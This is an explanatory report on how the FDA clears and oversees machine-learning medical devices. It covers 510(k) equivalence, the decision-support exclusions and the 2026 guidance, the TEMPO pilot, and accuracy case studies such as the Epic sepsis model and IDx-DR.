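# How the FDA clears machine-learning medical devices, and what the number cleared shows about their safety

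## What the FDA regulates and what clearance means

An AI-enabled medical device is one that contains a machine-learning model (software that derives its rules from examples) or other AI software. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell these devices. Its public list of those it has authorized had about 1,600 entries in September 2026.

Scaida BrainCT-ICH, from the Canadian company mlHealth 360, is one of these devices. It analyzes head CT scans made without contrast dye, from patients aged 22 and over, for intracranial hemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. It reports only whether a bleed is suspected. The result goes to the radiologists' worklist of waiting scans, where a flag prompts a radiologist to open that scan sooner. The software does not identify the type of bleed or remove any scans from the list, so a radiologist still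 has to read every scan in full. The FDA (2025) cleared it on November 25, 2025, after the company compared it with InferRead CT Stroke.AI, a program already on the market for the same purpose.

Under a September 2026 executive order, the FDA (2026) now calls AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI" on its web pages and in other non-statutory documents, so both the old and new terms appear there.

### The 1976 law and the three risk classes

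The legal test that Scaida passed is much older than software of this kind. Until 1976 the FDA could act against misbranded or adulterated devices, but it had no control over the introduction of new ones. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that went on sale in 1970, caused serious infections and a few deaths, and Congress also learned of possible hazards from pacemakers, artificial heart valves and catheters. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments, which became law on May 28, 1976.

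The law sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need to give a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA gives everyday examples of each:

- Class I devices, such as elastic bandages and tongue depressors, carry a low risk. They need only general controls, which apply to every device and include registration, truthful labeling and good manufacturing practice. Most need no FDA review before sale.
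- Class II devices, such as dialysis equipment and many catheters, carry a moderate risk. The FDA can add special controls, such as particular tests or labels, for every device of one type.
- Class III devices, such as mechanical heart valves and implantable infusion pumps, carry the highest risk and generally need premarket approval.

Scaida is in class II. Most radiological imaging devices are too, according to *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by FDA staff (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026).

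A new device is in class III by default unless the FDA finds it substantially equivalent to a suitable device already on the market, called the predicate. This exception began as a transitional measure. Congress could not pull every existing device off the market while the FDA reviewed it, so it let those devices stay. It also did not want their makers to have a monopoly while competitors waited for approval, so it allowed equivalent new devices to be sold too. The pathway is named after section 510(k) of the amended statute, which requires a company to notify the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling a device.

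### Cleared, granted and approved

In its lists of recent decisions, the FDA uses a different term for each of its main pathways. It describes 510(k) devices as cleared, De Novo requests as granted and premarket applications as approved. De Novo is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device that have no predicate. "Authorized" covers all three outcomes. "FDA registered" means only that a company has registered its facility and listed its devices, and the FDA warns that the resulting database entry does not indicate approval, clearance or authorization.

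Clearance and approval rest on different legal standards.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Substantial equivalence | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| What the company must show | The same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technology or different technology that is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness | Enough valid scientific evidence for a reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective for its intended uses |
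| Basis of the decision | Comparison with a marketed device | Evidence about the device itself |
| Usual risk class | II | III |

A company that gives the impression that its device is officially approved because it went through the 510(k) process has misbranded it, which is an offense under device law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012; 21 CFR 807.97), a finding of substantial equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". The FDA pointed mlHealth 360 to this rule in the clearance letter for Scaida. A hospital buyer who reads "FDA approved" in a brochure for triage software should ask for the submission number and check which decision the FDA made.

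### Does clearance mean that a device is safe?

The best-known answer to what clearance means comes from Lora Lohr's lawsuit against Medtronic. Her Medtronic pacemaker failed in 1990, three years after she received it, and she needed emergency surgery. Her physician thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared that lead in 1982, within two months of Medtronic's notification, as equivalent to devices sold before the 1976 law. Medtronic argued that federal regulation of the lead barred her state-law claims.

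The U.S. Supreme Court let her claim of negligent design go ahead. Quoting the appeals court, it wrote that the 510(k) process "is focused on equivalence, not safety". If the older device was dangerous, an equivalent one might be too. The FDA had never formally reviewed the design of this lead for safety or effectiveness under the 1976 law. The Court also cited congressional testimony from 1987 that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), however, the Court held that premarket approval does bar common-law claims challenging a device's safety or effectiveness.

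According to the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, which carries the public list, the listed devices have met the premarket requirements, "including a focused review of the device's overall safety and effectiveness". The agency adds that this review includes evaluating whether the studies were appropriate for the device's intended use and technology.

Changes in the law since Lohr's lead was cleared give this reply some support. The *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990* wrote a definition of substantial equivalence into the statute. If a device's technology differs from its predicate's, the manufacturer must now show that the device is "as safe and effective as a legally marketed device", with clinical data if the FDA considers them necessary. The act also ruled out predicates that the FDA has removed from the market, and it created special controls, which can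 include guidelines on the clinical data that a 510(k) should contain. The Court ruled in 1996, after the act, but the clearance it considered dated from 1982. Some lawyers have argued that the amendments made the Court's remark out of date, though a commentary on the legal site Mondaq concedes that the idea "has been hard to shake".

A later law, by contrast, limits what the FDA may request. The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) identifies three laws, from 1976, 1990 and 1997, as the present framework. The 1997 law introduced the rule that regulators call the least burdensome principle. When a new device's technology differs from the predicate's, the FDA may request only the information it needs to decide whether the devices are equivalent. The statute defines this as the minimum that would support the decision, and it leaves the standard for equivalence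 unchanged.

So the Court's phrase is too strong for a device cleared today, because FDA does consider safety, though it does so by comparing the device with an older one, called the predicate. In *The 510(k) Program* (2014), its guidance for companies and reviewers, FDA says that principles of safety and effectiveness underlie every 510(k) decision, and acknowledges that it relies in part on its earlier judgment of the predicate. A clearance can therefore be no more reassuring than the evidence behind the predicate.

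Scaida is an example of how little of that evidence the public may see. The company's published summary compares Scaida with InferRead feature by feature and marks nearly every row "Same". The company concludes that Scaida is as safe and effective as InferRead, but the summary gives no accuracy figures for InferRead, so readers cannot use it to check that conclusion.

### How companies measure accuracy

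To measure accuracy, a company needs a reference standard, the best available answer to whether each patient has the condition. Delfino and colleagues list another type of scan and the consensus of an expert panel as two usual sources in clinical studies. According to the summary, three neuroradiologists labeled 294 existing scans for Scaida, and the most experienced of them settled ties. About 64 percent of the scans showed a bleed.

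Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the device flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the device doesn't flag. Scaida flagged 163 of the 188 scans with a bleed and missed 25, for a sensitivity of 86.7 percent. It gave false alarms on 12 of the 106 scans without a bleed, for a specificity of 88.7 percent. Because the 294 scans are a sample, the company also reported 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of true values reasonably compatible with the results. These were 81.1 to 90.8 percent for sensitivity and 81.2 to 93.4 percent for specificity. The company had aimed to keep the lower end of both intervals above 80 percent.

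Neither measure tells a radiologist how far to trust a flag. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on how common the condition is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the test set, 163 of the software's 175 flags were correct, a positive predictive value of 93 percent. If a hospital found bleeds on 10 percent of its head scans, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 87 correct flags and 102 false ones per 1,000 scans, and the positive predictive value would fall to 46 percent.

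It also matters where the test scans came from. Developers use training data to set the model's parameters, and they need separate test data to estimate how well it will work on new patients. A model tested on its own training cases can score well by reproducing their peculiarities. Even new cases from the same hospital are an easier test than cases from elsewhere, because the scanners and the mix of patients are similar to those in the training data. Scaida's test scans came from three US institutions. Two were independent of the development data, which implies that the third was not, and the summary does not give separate results for each institution.

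### What the software does with an image

Radiology accounts for most AI-enabled devices, and the same error rate can mean different things for patients depending on the software's task.

Triage software such as Scaida changes the order in which radiologists read scans. The FDA (2026) has since cleared another product, Annalise Enterprise, under the same triage regulation. When triage software misses a bleed, the scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue, and the patient loses the time a flag would have saved. False alarms can push other urgent scans back. Radiologists may also come to treat an unflagged scan as normal, a use for which the FDA did not clear the software.

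Detection software marks suspicious spots on an image, such as a possible nodule in the lung. If it misses a spot, the person reading the image may miss it too, and a false mark may lead to more tests. Characterization software assesses a finding, for instance by estimating how likely a lump is to be cancer. An error can lead to an unnecessary biopsy or lead a doctor to skip a necessary one. Measurement software calculates quantities such as the volume of a tumor or the pumping capacity of the heart. A wrong number is hard to spot unless someone repeats the measurement, and it can change a treatment decision.

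Reconstruction software works earlier than any of these, turning the scanner's raw signals into the picture. Related enhancement software sharpens the picture or removes noise. Both can introduce errors before anyone reads the image. Delfino and colleagues warn that such software can erase a real lesion or create the appearance of disease while making the image look better.

They illustrate this with a CT study by Jensen and colleagues of cancer that had spread to the liver. Three readers rated the quality of AI-reconstructed images, made with a reduced radiation dose, slightly higher than that of conventional images at the standard dose (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5). Yet they found only 136 of 161 lesions on the AI images, compared with 159 on the conventional ones. This shows that readers can prefer the images on which they miss more lesions. Because the study changed the dose and the reconstruction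 method together, it is unclear how much of the loss was due to the AI.

Clearance offers limited protection against this failure. Many imaging devices enter the market with a very general indication, such as producing images of the whole body, which their makers support with laboratory tests and overall ratings of image quality. Delfino and colleagues explain that companies generally do not submit evidence on specific clinical tasks for such devices, so a hospital cannot assume that anyone has tested whether small liver tumors can be found in the images a cleared reconstruction program produces.

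## Deciding whether software needs FDA review

Scaida clearly needed FDA review because it analyzes CT scans. Much other hospital software is harder to classify. For example, a program that searches a patient's chart for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may or may not legally be a medical device. If it is not, it does not need clearance. The FDA also sometimes chooses not to enforce the rules for software that qualifies as a device.

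### The definition and its exceptions

Federal law defines a device mainly by its purpose. The definition, which the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) reproduces in a footnote, covers any instrument, machine, implant or "similar or related article" intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A wristband sold to track a jogger's pulse is therefore a wellness product, but it would be a medical device if it were sold to detect an abnormal heart rhythm, whatever type of algorithm it used.

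In the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016, Congress removed five kinds of software function from this definition. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list them:

- administrative support for a health care facility
- encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, unrelated to any disease
- electronic patient records
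- transfer, storage, conversion and display of data and results
- some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians decide on care

The law excludes software from FDA oversight function by function. A hospital's records system can contain a billing module that is not a device and a stroke alarm that is one, and the FDA then oversees only the alarm. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) explains that the health secretary can bring an excluded function back under oversight, after notice and public comment, by finding that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

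### The four criteria for decision support

The exclusion for decision support matters most for machine learning, and it is the hardest to apply. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
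3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that person recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA has issued guidance, which is not legally binding, on how it interprets these criteria. The consultancy Innolitics has transcribed the current text as *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

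The ban on images and signals keeps nearly all radiology software, including Scaida, under FDA oversight. It also covers some software that doesn't use images, because the FDA counts repeated measurements as a "pattern". Readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, and so are hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information instead, and vital signs taken at separate appointments generally aren't a pattern. A developer can therefore turn a program into a device just by giving it the same measurement more often. Software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings can stay outside the FDA's active oversight, but if it also measures something on the scan, the FDA treats it as a device.

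The third criterion excludes advice to patients and their caregivers, so an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose is a device. To meet the criterion, software for doctors has to inform their judgment, not direct it. The FDA counts a ranked list of treatments for a heart-rhythm disorder as informing, and a specific diagnosis or instruction as directing.

The FDA does not expect a doctor who independently reviews a machine-learning model's result to trace how thousands of learned parameters produced it, which is rarely possible. It recommends that the developer explain in plain language what information the software uses, how it works in general, what data went into developing it and how well it did in validation studies. For each patient, the software should also show relevant details such as missing inputs.

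In one of the FDA's examples, a program counts as a device only because its developer discloses too little. The program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The decision is not urgent, and the developer clearly states the software's purpose and users. But the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, show whether the training and validation data were independent, or identify the variables that drove each recommendation. The developer could change the program's status by disclosing this information, without changing the model.

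Software for urgent decisions needs FDA review even if it discloses the basis for its suggestions. People tend to over-rely on automated suggestions (automation bias), and the FDA reasons that someone in a hurry has too little time to check that basis.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 decision-support guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version on January 29 with a minor correction. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) keeps the four criteria, because they are set by statute, but changes how the agency interprets and enforces them.

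| Question | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Does one specific recommendation make the software a device? | Yes | Yes, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| What about a risk score for a particular disease? | It counts as a specific output, so the software is a device | The FDA dropped this general statement and gives some risk scores as examples of software it will leave alone |
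| What about urgent decisions? | The software fails both the support and the independent-review criteria | The software still fails the independent-review criterion |
| What is medical information about a patient? | Information that clinicians normally discuss and whose relevance they accept | Normal discussion no longer settles the matter, but well-understood and accepted sources must support the information's relevance |

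The FDA's new treatment of risk scores is the most important change for machine learning, because so many models produce a probability. Faruq and Deoras give the example of a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA will now not regulate this program, but it will if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

This is enforcement discretion, which means the FDA chooses not to enforce a legal requirement against certain products. The cardiovascular program is still legally a device, but it can be sold without the FDA seeing any evidence that its predictions are accurate.

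Critics of the old guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The Reason Foundation, which favors lighter regulation, says in its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* that developers remove useful features, such as timely alerts and exact probabilities, to keep their products from becoming devices, which leaves clinicians with weaker tools. The 2026 guidance reduces this incentive for software that supports less urgent decisions, but developers who want to avoid review still have a reason to leave out urgent alerts.

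The FDA issued the guidance without first asking for public comment, which the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for revisions of this size. They quote the FDA's commissioner as saying the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

On the same day, the FDA revised its policy on general wellness products, which are low-risk products for a healthy lifestyle. Under the new version, a wearable may estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose without FDA review only if its sensor does not pierce the skin, its maker does not present it as a substitute for an authorized device, and it does not guide medical treatment. If the readings look like clinical ones, the maker must have validated them, though its own tests can suffice. The product may suggest seeing a professional about an unusual reading,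 but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. According to *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* (Reuter, 2026), the wearables company Whoop changed its blood-pressure feature to meet the FDA's wellness requirements, and the agency withdrew its warning in June 2026. The FDA cautions that falling under this policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

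### One sepsis predictor, three makers

Suppose a model reads laboratory results, diagnoses and vital signs from a hospital chart, estimates the chance of sepsis, and alerts a nurse when the estimate passes a threshold. A hospital might get this model as a feature of its records system, as a separate product, or from its own data scientists.

The exclusion for electronic patient records covers keeping and showing records, not analyzing them to reach a diagnosis. A records vendor's sepsis alarm therefore has to pass the test for decision support, and it fails. Faruq and Deoras list software that detects sepsis from patient information and raises an alarm as an example of a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. If the model uses hourly vital signs, it also fails because it analyzes a pattern. The new enforcement discretion doesn't cover the alarm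 either, because it applies only to software that leaves time for independent review.

The legal answer is the same for a company that sells the model separately. Such products can go through FDA review. In April 2024 the agency granted a De Novo request for Sepsis ImmunoScore, a sepsis tool from Prenosis.

Software that a hospital builds for its own use is harder to classify. The definition of a device depends on intended use, not on who wrote the software, so a hospital's own sepsis alarm fits it as well as a commercial one does. But premarket notification is required of companies that put devices into commercial distribution, and a hospital that runs a model on its own wards isn't selling it. FDA registration rules also exempt licensed practitioners who make devices solely for use in their own practice. The rule gives physicians, dentists and optometrists as examples, so it is unclear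 whether the exemption covers a hospital network that runs one model on thousands of patients. Models that hospitals develop internally frequently fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction in practice, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026).

So the same alarm, with the same errors, can reach patients with or without outside review, depending on who built it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

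Epic Systems, a large US vendor of hospital records software, offered its customers a proprietary model that scored patients for sepsis throughout their stay. By 2021, hundreds of US hospitals had started using it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the sepsis model's accuracy at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The researchers looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7 percent. The researchers compared these cases with the scores the model had produced before sepsis began, counting a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

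The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent, yet it produced alerts in 6,971 stays, 18 percent of the total. Its positive predictive value was 12 percent, meaning that share of alerts was for patients who developed sepsis. Many of those correct alerts were of little use because clinicians had already begun treatment. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis, or 7 percent, were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time.

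Wong and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve, which does not depend on the alert threshold. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63 at Michigan.

These results come from one health system, and a lower threshold would have caught more cases but produced more alerts. The study was not designed to test whether the alerts changed patient outcomes. Epic later released a revised model that hospitals can fit to their own data, so the figures should not be applied to that version. Even so, the gap between Epic's numbers and Michigan's is large, and hospitals learned of it from academics after the model was in wide use.

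Epic had sold the model without FDA clearance. The Prenosis decision is consistent with this, because if the FDA had already cleared Epic's model, Prenosis could have used it as a predicate instead of making a De Novo request. The FDA published drafts of its decision-support guidance in 2017 and 2019, but it did not issue the final version, which classified software that gives urgent alarms as a device, until September 2022. It would therefore be unfair to say that Epic ignored a clear rule.

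Nobody can know whether an FDA review would have stopped the model. A 510(k) would probably have produced a public summary with some test results, which hospitals could have compared with their own. Hospitals still lack such information for many products. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says that dozens of sepsis models are on the market and that health systems cannot compare basic facts about them, such as which predictors they use. It describes an unnamed model that treated an order for intravenous antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection.

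### Gottlieb's proposal for hospital-built models

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wants Congress to settle the status of models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. In a 2026 opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum*, he argued that these models need their own framework, rather than being regulated as commercial devices or left unregulated. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society interviewed three experts for its article *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, and all three supported the plan. Three interviews are too few to show how hospitals, device companies or patients would respond.

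UC San Diego, which runs an academic medical center, instead asks for one approach to all health AI tools, whether a records vendor, an AI company or a researcher developed them. The disagreement is over whether a tool's risk depends on who developed it. A center that builds its own model has the patients' data and can correct the model's errors, and requiring a full device submission for software it will never sell could stop it from building one. But a missed case of sepsis harms the patient equally whoever wrote the code, and a hospital that checks its own model has a conflict of interest.

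Hospitals also vary in how much they check AI models themselves. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) cites research in which 61 percent of hospitals using AI had tested their models' accuracy locally, and only 44 percent had used their own data to check for bias. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and smaller hospitals are more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances. A framework limited to academic centers would not help them.

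### The TEMPO pilot

In December 2025 the FDA went further than its guidance and announced the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot. It lets selected companies offer a device to patients for a new use, and collect evidence, before the FDA has authorized that use. The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a payment model in which Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions.

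The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* requires a company to be based in the United States and its device to support outpatient care that a clinician supervises. The eligible conditions fall into four groups: early metabolic and heart risks, such as high blood pressure and prediabetes; established diabetes and heart or kidney disease; chronic musculoskeletal pain; and depression or anxiety. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten companies in each group. It will not accept devices that could pose a serious risk to patients.

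A selected company can ask the FDA not to enforce the requirement for premarket authorization. It can also ask for relief from the rules for investigational devices, including informed consent and review by an ethics board. In return, it collects and reports data on how patients do. The FDA suggests interim reports, for example every six months, and expects each company eventually to submit a 510(k) or another application based partly on the results. The FDA relaxes enforcement only for care within ACCESS, so a company that wants to sell its device elsewhere for the same purpose still needs authorization.

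On July 22, 2026, the FDA named Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, as the first participant. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* counted four by August 21:

| Company | Device | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Helps screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes and improve control of blood sugar |
| Cadence Solutions | HypertensionOS | Helps clinicians adjust medication for adults with stage 2 high blood pressure |
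| Limbic | Unpacked | Delivers cognitive behavioral therapy through an AI voice agent to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety |
| SonderMind | A smartphone app | Helps adults with moderate depression or anxiety, alongside therapy or medication |

The products from Cadence and Limbic use generative AI, for which the FDA has no formal guidance, though it has asked for public comments and received hundreds (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

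Officials defend the pilot as a way to get useful technology to people with chronic illness while learning how it performs in ordinary care. In the FDA's announcement, Abe Sutton, who directs Medicare's Innovation Center, pointed out that ACCESS pays for measurable improvements in health rather than individual services. Digital products change quickly, so a study of an early version may have little bearing on the one patients eventually use. A TEMPO device also has more safeguards than the unreviewed sepsis models, because the FDA knows who makes it, has looked at safety information and receives reports.

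The main objection, made in Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), is that the government is letting medical AI "reach patients first and prove its safety later". This is partly unfair, because before the FDA selects a company, it looks for data showing that the device is adequately safe. Proof that the device works comes later. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the selected devices for their pilot uses.

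An ineffective product can still harm patients. A patient with significant depression may spend weeks using a voice agent that does not help, and bad advice on blood-pressure medication can lead to fainting or leave a dangerous condition uncontrolled. The rule against serious risk therefore depends heavily on the supervising clinician. If the FDA also waives informed consent for a device, patients may not learn that they are helping to test it.

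The data may also be hard to interpret, because the FDA's list of useful information for applicants includes performance goals and a statistical plan but does not mention a comparison group. People often join a program when their blood pressure or mood is unusually bad, and many would improve somewhat without it. A company could therefore meet its goal without showing how much of the improvement came from its device.

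### Software outside the device count

Much clinical machine learning never appears on the FDA's public list. The list omits decision support that meets the four criteria, risk scores under enforcement discretion, most models that hospitals build for themselves, and TEMPO products that have no authorization for any use. The Epic Sepsis Model was also missing from the list while hundreds of hospitals were using it. The Regulatory Review describes generative tools as the fastest-growing category of clinical AI and as operating in a regulatory blind spot.

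A hospital buyer who cannot find a product on the list should ask the vendor why. If the vendor says the software is not a device, it should be able to explain how the software meets each of the four criteria for exclusion. It should also have already written the plain-language account of inputs, data and validation results that the FDA recommends. If it cannot produce that account, the buyer has good reason to doubt the claim.

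## Choosing the pathway to market

A company whose software counts as a device normally needs the FDA's authorization before selling it, and usually starts by searching the agency's public databases for a predicate. If it finds a close match, it files a 510(k). If it finds none and the device's risk is low or moderate, it can make a De Novo request. Premarket approval is for devices that need more than special controls to be reasonably safe and effective.

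### Evidence, cost and time

The fees below, from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page, apply from October 1, 2026 through September 30, 2027.

| | 510(k) | De Novo | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the FDA has to decide | Whether the device is substantially equivalent to one already sold | Whether general and special controls can give a reasonable assurance that this new type of device is safe and effective | Whether there is a reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective |
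| Usual evidence for AI software | Comparison with the predicate, and accuracy tests, often on stored images | Accuracy tests, often a clinical study, and an analysis of the risks and how to reduce them | Clinical studies and detailed manufacturing information |
| Standard fee | $28,653 | $191,020 | $636,732 |
| Small-business fee | $7,163 | $47,755 | $159,183 |
| FDA's target for a decision | 90 days | 150 days | 180 days, or 320 with an outside panel |

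The targets come from an agreement between the FDA and the device industry. They exclude the days the FDA spends waiting for the company to supply more information, so the total wait is often much longer.

The 510(k) is the cheapest option, and earlier clearances give a company a rough idea of what evidence the FDA will expect. But the company has to keep its claims close to the predicate's. A maker of triage software can't use a triage predicate to claim that its product diagnoses bleeds without a radiologist.

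De Novo lets a company make a claim that no device on the market has. The fee is nearly seven times that of a 510(k), and competitors can then use the new device as their predicate, though they must meet its special controls, which often resemble tests the first company has already done. In fiscal 2025, the FDA received 4,151 510(k)s and 69 De Novo requests, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. Small businesses made up 81 percent of the De Novo applicants, so most could pay the reduced fee.

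Software companies rarely choose premarket approval if they have an alternative. It does have two attractions: competitors can't use an approved device as a 510(k) predicate, and under *Riegel* approval blocks many lawsuits over the device's safety. But fewer products now need it. The FDA has moved radiology software that both detects and diagnoses disease from class III to class II, as Carey, in *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*, reports. (CAD stands for computer-aided detection or diagnosis.)

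A company that is unsure of its device's class can ask the FDA in writing for $8,596, or half that if it is a small business. It can also discuss its plans with reviewers for free before submitting. These fees will change again, because the fee program expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA (2026) has announced a public meeting on renewing it through 2032.

### How the FDA decides equivalence

The FDA's 2014 guidance on the 510(k) program turns the legal definition into a series of questions, which the reviewer answers in order:

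1. Is the predicate legally marketed? If not, the company needs another one.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, the new device is not substantially equivalent.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as design, materials and software? If so, the new device is substantially equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness? If so, the new device is not substantially equivalent.
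5. If they don't, are the company's test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate? The FDA clears the device only if both answers are yes.

At step 4, the FDA rules out the 510(k) pathway for a device if its new technology raises a significant safety or effectiveness concern that did not apply to the predicate. Replacing hand-written rules with a neural network usually raises no such concern. Both kinds of program can miss a bleed, for example, and the company addresses that concern with test results at step 5. Machine-learning software can therefore have a predicate that contains no machine learning.

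A program that kept retraining itself on each hospital's scans would be harder to clear through a 510(k). If the predicate's model never changed, the FDA didn't have to consider whether its accuracy would drift after sale. The FDA could treat that as a different question and reject the 510(k), even if the new program scored well when tested.

Step 2 leaves some room for judgment. The new device's indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, can differ from the predicate's without changing the intended use. A company may also cite several predicates, but it may not take the intended use from one and the technology from another, because the new device would then not be equivalent to either.

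A company that fails at step 5 can resubmit with better data. One that fails at step 2 or 4 needs a different predicate or a different pathway, and its device is in class III unless the FDA reclassifies it. Since July 2012, a company that knows it has no predicate has been able to go straight to De Novo, as the FDA explains in its letters granting De Novo requests. Before that, it had to file a 510(k) and wait for the FDA to reject it.

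### The least burdensome requirement

Under the least burdensome rule, the FDA may request only the minimum information it needs at step 5 to judge the differences in technology. A similar rule for premarket approval requires the FDA to consider the least burdensome appropriate way to evaluate effectiveness. In 2016, Congress also ordered the agency to train its reviewers to apply the rule.

In practice, a reviewer who wants a clinical trial must be able to name a question about the device that only a trial can answer. If stored scans with reliable labels would answer it, the company can object. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 510(k) clearance does not require a prospective study, one that enrolls patients and then follows them through the test.

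The rule also helps explain why companies can sell image-reconstruction software without showing that doctors can still find small tumors in the images. Doctors use scanners for a huge number of tasks. Studying even one task requires experts to establish the right answers and several readers to interpret the images, and the result may not hold for other tasks. Delfino and colleagues write that demanding a clinical study for every possible task would not be least burdensome. A company that wants to advertise a particular task can supply evidence for it and request a narrower indication.

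The law ties the evidence a company must provide to the question the FDA has to decide. This is a sensible way to avoid pointless studies, and it spares small companies costs they might not survive. But a hospital may have a different question, such as whether triage software shortens the time to treatment, and it can't assume that the FDA required anyone to find out.

### IDx-DR and the devices that followed

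Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. The Iowa company IDx designed its software, IDx-DR, for use in primary-care offices. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes. Without needing a clinician to interpret the photographs, the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should therefore see an eye specialist.

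The FDA had never authorized an AI system to make a diagnosis on its own, so IDx had no predicate and filed a De Novo request. The agency received it on January 12, 2018, and granted it on April 11, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN180001*.

The main evidence was a prospective trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary-care offices. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. IDx, which Abràmoff founded, froze the software before the trial began. Ordinary office staff took the pictures after four hours of training. For the reference standard, specialist photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a separate scan of the retina, and an independent reading center in Wisconsin graded them.

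The researchers could analyze results for 819 participants:

| | Correct results | Adjusted estimate | 95 percent confidence interval | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% |

The estimates are adjusted partly because the researchers recruited extra patients who were likely to have the disease. Both estimates exceeded the goals that IDx had discussed with the FDA beforehand, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the goal of 85 percent, so the true sensitivity could be lower than that. Of the 238 people the software flagged, 173 had the disease, a positive predictive value of 73 percent.

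Missing data weaken the result a little. Forty participants had no complete grade from the reading center. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent and its specificity 89.8 percent. The software rejected another 33 participants' photographs as too poor to use, and 10 of those participants had more than mild retinopathy. The office would have to send such patients to a specialist or risk missing the disease.

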